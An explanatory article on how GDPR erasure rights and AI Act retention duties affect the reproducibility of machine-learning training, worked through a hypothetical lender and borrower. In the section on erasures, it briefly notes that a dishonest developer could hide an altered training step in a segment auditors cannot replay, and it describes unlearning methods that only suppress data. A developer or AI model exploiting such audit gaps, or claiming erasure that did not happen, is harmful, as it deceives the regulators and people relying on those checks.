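**Storage limitation** means a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. The GDPR doesn't specify how long that is, so the lender has to set a period for each purpose and justify it.

**Purpose limitation** requires a company to state its purposes when it collects data and not to use the data later in an incompatible way. If the lender told applicants in 2019 only that it would use their details to decide on their loans, training a model is a new purpose. Unless the applicants consent or a law provides for it, the lender has to assess whether the two purposes are compatible by considering how closely they are linked, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect applicants, and what safeguards it has.

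Both rules are looser for statistics and scientific research, but the lender would struggle to rely on that. According to the GDPR's preamble, the results of statistical processing should not be used to support decisions about particular people, which is what a credit-scoring model is for.

The **right to erasure** in Article 17 lets people demand deletion on six grounds. The lender is most likely to face three: it no longer needs the data, it processed the data unlawfully, or the person has successfully objected to the processing. It has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

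Article 17 also has five exceptions. The two most relevant here let a company keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The first covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so the lender couldn't use America's 25-month rule for loan applications to refuse a deletion request from a borrower in France. The exception for legal claims doesn't mention any country, so it may cover evidence for an American lawsuit.

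The lender has to assess each erasure request separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a survey of 764 organisations in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Some organisations assumed the exceptions applied automatically, and one applied its longest retention period to all its data. In an earlier case, Malta's regulator ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quotation, because no law required the insurer to keep it. But refusals are often lawful. One regulator found that in most of the complaints it received, companies were entitled to keep the data.

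The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from two narrow provisions. If the AI Act required the lender to keep its training data, the lender could refuse an erasure request under the GDPR's exception for legal obligations. But the Act's ten-year retention rule covers documents, and a lender that refused because of Article 74 would be relying on the weaker reading of a disputed provision.

The GDPR ties deletion to the company's purposes, which can include investigating errors in a model that is still in use, if the company told people so. TechGDPR's *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* therefore goes too far when it argues that companies must delete raw personal data as soon as training ends. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions) said that joint guidelines with the Commission on how the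 GDPR and the AI Act interact would follow later that year.

### Sensitive data used to find bias

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects. This makes some kinds of discrimination hard to detect, because a lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't easily check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently.

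Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, allows an exception. The provider of a high-risk system may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider uses state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
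- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Companies that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI systems and models, may rely on the same exception if the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The article already applies so that providers can prepare for the main duties for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027. It doesn't cover sex or age, because the GDPR doesn't class them as sensitive data.

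Suppose the lender asks 4,000 borrowers for their ethnicity and finds that its model would have rejected 18% of the minority borrowers who repaid, compared with 10% of the other borrowers who repaid. The model's weight on postcodes caused the gap, which falls to one percentage point when the lender removes them. The lender must then delete the ethnicity data, even if its retention policy allowed another year. It can keep the percentages and the test code, but nobody can repeat the test exactly.

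The article doesn't explain when a bias counts as corrected. The lender could argue that it needs the data until it has checked whether the gap has reopened after the next retraining. But "whichever comes first" makes it hard to justify keeping the data indefinitely for monitoring. The lender would be safer setting a short retention period at the start and collecting a new sample for each later test.

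### Orders to destroy models as well as data

A regulator may also order deletion because a company collected or used the data unlawfully. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a regulator can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. The regulator may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. A developer with a good manifest can show which records were unlawful and which models used them, so it risks losing less.

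Whether a model trained on personal data can stay in use may depend on whether it is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous if the chance of extracting anyone's training data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Regulators assess anonymity case by case and don't simply accept the developer's claim. The lender's scoring model should pass, since its 50 weights can't hold two million loan histories. The lender's language model might not, so the lender should check whether a court or regulator has found that the vendor trained it unlawfully.

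In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and to destroy any algorithms derived from it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted similar terms for its face-recognition system in 2023.

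These orders stop a company from profiting from data it had no right to use. They settled particular cases, so they don't establish that every model trained on unlawful data must be deleted.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by a group of authors over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. The settlement didn't require it to destroy any models. A judge had ruled in June that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

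If a developer destroys files on such terms, the models trained on them can stay in use, but nobody can repeat the training exactly. Buying and scanning the same books again would produce nearly the same text, but not identical files.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022, a list of about 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries appeared to lead to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, and LAION withdrew the dataset.

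In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. Child protection organisations had supplied lists of known links and image hashes, so LAION could find matches without looking at the images. It removed 2,236 suspect links, or about one in every 2.6 million. It also left out a much larger number of harmless links, because otherwise anyone could have found the abuse images by comparing the two versions.

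Researchers who had trained on the original list could no longer lawfully repeat their work exactly, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. A model trained on the cleaned version would probably get about the same test scores, so researchers could still check most scientific findings, but they could not use it to audit the old model's exact training.

### How much one erasure destroys

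Bitwise reproducibility and determinism both require every record, so one erased loan is enough to end them. Suppose each of the two million people in the lender's training data has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a successful erasure request in a given year. The chance of a year with no such requests is

(1 − 0.00001)^2,000,000 ≈ 0.000000002

or 2 in a billion. The lender should therefore assume that it can repeat a training run exactly only for a limited time.

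The damage is more limited for a run like Open-1B's, in which each of about 810 stretches starts from a saved checkpoint. Erasing one document prevents auditors from replaying the stretch that used it, but they can still replay the others. After 100 random erasures, they could replay about 88% of the stretches, and after 1,000, about 29%. However, a dishonest developer could hide an altered step in a stretch that nobody can replay. Checkpoints don't limit the damage for the lender's program because it goes through every loan many times, so one missing record affects the whole run.

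The best time for an exact replay is straight after training. The lender could have an outside auditor repeat the run and sign a statement that the result matched. If a borrower's record is erased a year later, the statement will still be evidence of how the lender made the model, though nobody will be able to check it by repeating the run.

### Seven proposed remedies

In this table, "exact" means determinism, or bitwise reproducibility if the training software supports it.

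| Remedy | What reproduction survives | Does the data still count as personal? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only hashes and manifests | None, unless another copy of the data turns up | Often, for the hash of one record; rarely, for the hash of a whole dataset |
| Pseudonymised archive | Exact, if the model never used the removed details | Yes, for the lender |
| Encrypted archive | Exact, while the key exists | Yes |
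| Destroy the key to one record | Statistical equivalence | Probably not, if no readable copy survives |
| Synthetic substitutes | Functional equivalence, or statistical equivalence at best | No, if they reveal nothing about a real person |
| Retrain without the record | Statistical equivalence to the old model; the new run is exactly repeatable | Yes, for the records that remain |
| Machine unlearning | Functional equivalence, if it works | Possibly, because the model may still hold some of the data |

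Hashes and manifests can prove that a copy of a file is genuine, but they can't be used to recreate the file. Someone could work out a borrower's income from the hash of a single loan record by repeated guessing, so the lender should erase that hash along with the record. The hash of the whole dataset is safer to keep, because someone could confirm a guess only if they had an exact copy of every other record and got every character of the missing one right.

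**Pseudonymisation** replaces names and similar details with codes. The data remains personal for anyone who can link the codes back to people, and the lender usually can because it also has the account records. The data may not be personal for an outsider. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

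The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from July 2026, follow that ruling. But digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that when a company anonymises data for its own internal use, the main question is whether the company itself can identify people. The lender therefore can't answer an erasure request by replacing the applicant's name with a number, because that doesn't count as deletion. The EDPB found organisations doing this.

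Encryption on its own changes even less, since the lender can decrypt the archive whenever it likes. It is more useful if each loan has its own key, because destroying that key makes the loan's record unreadable in every backup, including backups that nobody can alter. Two million 32-byte keys take up only 64 megabytes. The lender has to store the keys where it can delete them and be able to show that it destroyed every copy. If someone later found a way to break the encryption, the record would become readable again.

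The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable. When it isn't, an organisation should track erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. The regulators had not settled how quickly a company must remove data from backups, and half of those that took part raised concerns about current practice.

A model trained on synthetic records might score applicants nearly as well, but the lender has to generate those records while it can still lawfully use the real ones.

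**Retraining without the record** is the simplest remedy for the lender because it takes only an hour. The lender can collect deletion requests and retrain once a month. For a frontier laboratory, a full retraining run could cost $100 million, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

Even retraining a model without the deleted records can harm someone's privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few of the records can use deletion requests to reconstruct nearly all the others. For example, suppose a company publishes the median income of its customers and updates it after each deletion. Three real customers earn 2,100, 2,400 and 3,000, and an attacker adds two fake customers who earn 9,000 and 9,500. The median is 3,000. After the attacker has both fakes deleted, it is 2,400. The attacker has now learned two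 real customers' incomes, even though neither customer requested a deletion and the company fully removed the fake records.

**Machine unlearning** adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of certain records without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) gives the original test of success, which requires the adjusted model to be statistically identical to one retrained from scratch without those records.

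Current methods often fall short of this. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested models whose outputs suggested they had forgotten certain data. Adjusting features inside the models as they ran restored their accuracy on that data, so the information had been suppressed rather than removed. *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes attacks that recover much of the lost accuracy by retraining only a model's final layer. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) concludes that the accuracy of most methods, and whether anyone can certify that they worked, "remain poorly understood".

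Unlearning may still stop a language model from repeating someone's address. The EDPB mentions it among measures that can reduce harm to people, but doesn't treat it as proof of erasure. A developer should not tell a regulator that a record has been erased from a model just because the model no longer repeats it.

### One borrower's request

Suppose Ana borrowed from the lender in 2024 and finished repaying in June 2027. Her loan is in the dataset used to train the scoring model that went into service on 1 February 2028. She applied again in November 2028, and the model rejected her application. On 1 March 2029 she asks the lender to erase everything it holds about her and objects to any further use of her data for training.

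The lender has until 1 April to respond. Until it has decided on her objection, it should only store the disputed data and not train on it. It then considers each item separately:

| What the lender holds | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and loan payments | Keep until June 2032 | Anti-money-laundering law generally requires five years from the end of the relationship |
| Her loan in the training data | Erase | No law clearly requires this copy, and she has objected |
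| Payslip images from 2024 | Erase | The lender no longer needs them |
| Log of the November 2028 decision | Keep until at least May 2029, or longer if she might sue | AI Act logging rules, then legal claims |
| Scoring model | Keep | Tests show that nobody can extract her data from its 50 weights |
| Datasheet and test reports | Keep until 1 February 2038 | The AI Act's ten-year rule; they don't mention her |

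The hardest decision is whether to delete Ana's training record. The lender can refuse her objection if it has compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. Wanting to repeat an old training run exactly probably isn't a compelling enough reason, particularly if an auditor has already replayed that run.

The lender has a better argument about the combined effect of many requests, because people who defaulted have more reason to want their records erased. Its data includes 160,000 defaulters, 8% of the total. If half of them had their records erased and nobody else did, the default rate in the data would fall to about 4.2%, and a retrained model would underestimate the risk of every loan.

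The lender can solve that problem without keeping the records if it keeps a count of the defaulters it erased, with no details about them. If it erased a random half of the defaulters, the model's odds of default would be half what they should be, and adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the constant b in its formula would correct them. The correction fails if the erased defaulters differ from the rest, for example if most of them were self-employed. Keeping a count for each broad group would help, as long as no group is so small that its count identifies someone.

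The lender therefore erases Ana's loan record and destroys its key. It gives the remaining dataset a new hash and notes in the manifest that it removed one record from the dataset with the hash c83a, on what date and on what legal ground. It keeps her application number on a short list so that it can erase the record again if it restores an old backup. It also tells the vendor of its language model to erase any of her payslips the vendor received. The GDPR requires this notice unless it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Finally, the lender tells Ana what it has kept, why and until when, and how to complain to the regulator.

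The answer would be different if part-time workers were already suing over the scoring model and Ana's record was part of the evidence. The lender could then keep her record under the exception for legal claims, but it should move it to a restricted archive and erase it when the case ends.

### A decision order

For any other item, the lender can work through the same decisions in this order:

1. **Identify the duty.** The lender names the article, contract or court order that requires it to keep the item. "Compliance" is not an answer. If there is no such duty, it can keep personal data only for as long as its own lawful purpose lasts.
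2. **Establish exactly what the duty covers.** A duty to keep a description of the training data doesn't justify keeping the loans themselves.
3. **Set the end date.** This can be a date or an event, such as the end of a lawsuit, and someone has to be responsible for checking it. The longest period applies only to the items that need it.
4. **Find the least data that satisfies the duty.** A supervisor may need one snapshot rather than all of them, and a bias report may need only percentages.
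5. **Decide who may open the archive.** For a lawsuit, that might be two people from the legal team, acting together, with a log of every access. The modelling team should have no access, because data kept as evidence is not available for training.

The two duties can still conflict, for example if an American court orders the lender to preserve a loan record that an EU regulator has told it to erase. The lender should lock the record, tell both authorities at once and ask them to resolve the conflict before the erasure deadline, because deletion can't be undone. It may not keep material that is illegal to possess, such as the images behind some of the links in LAION-5B, and should report that material to the police.
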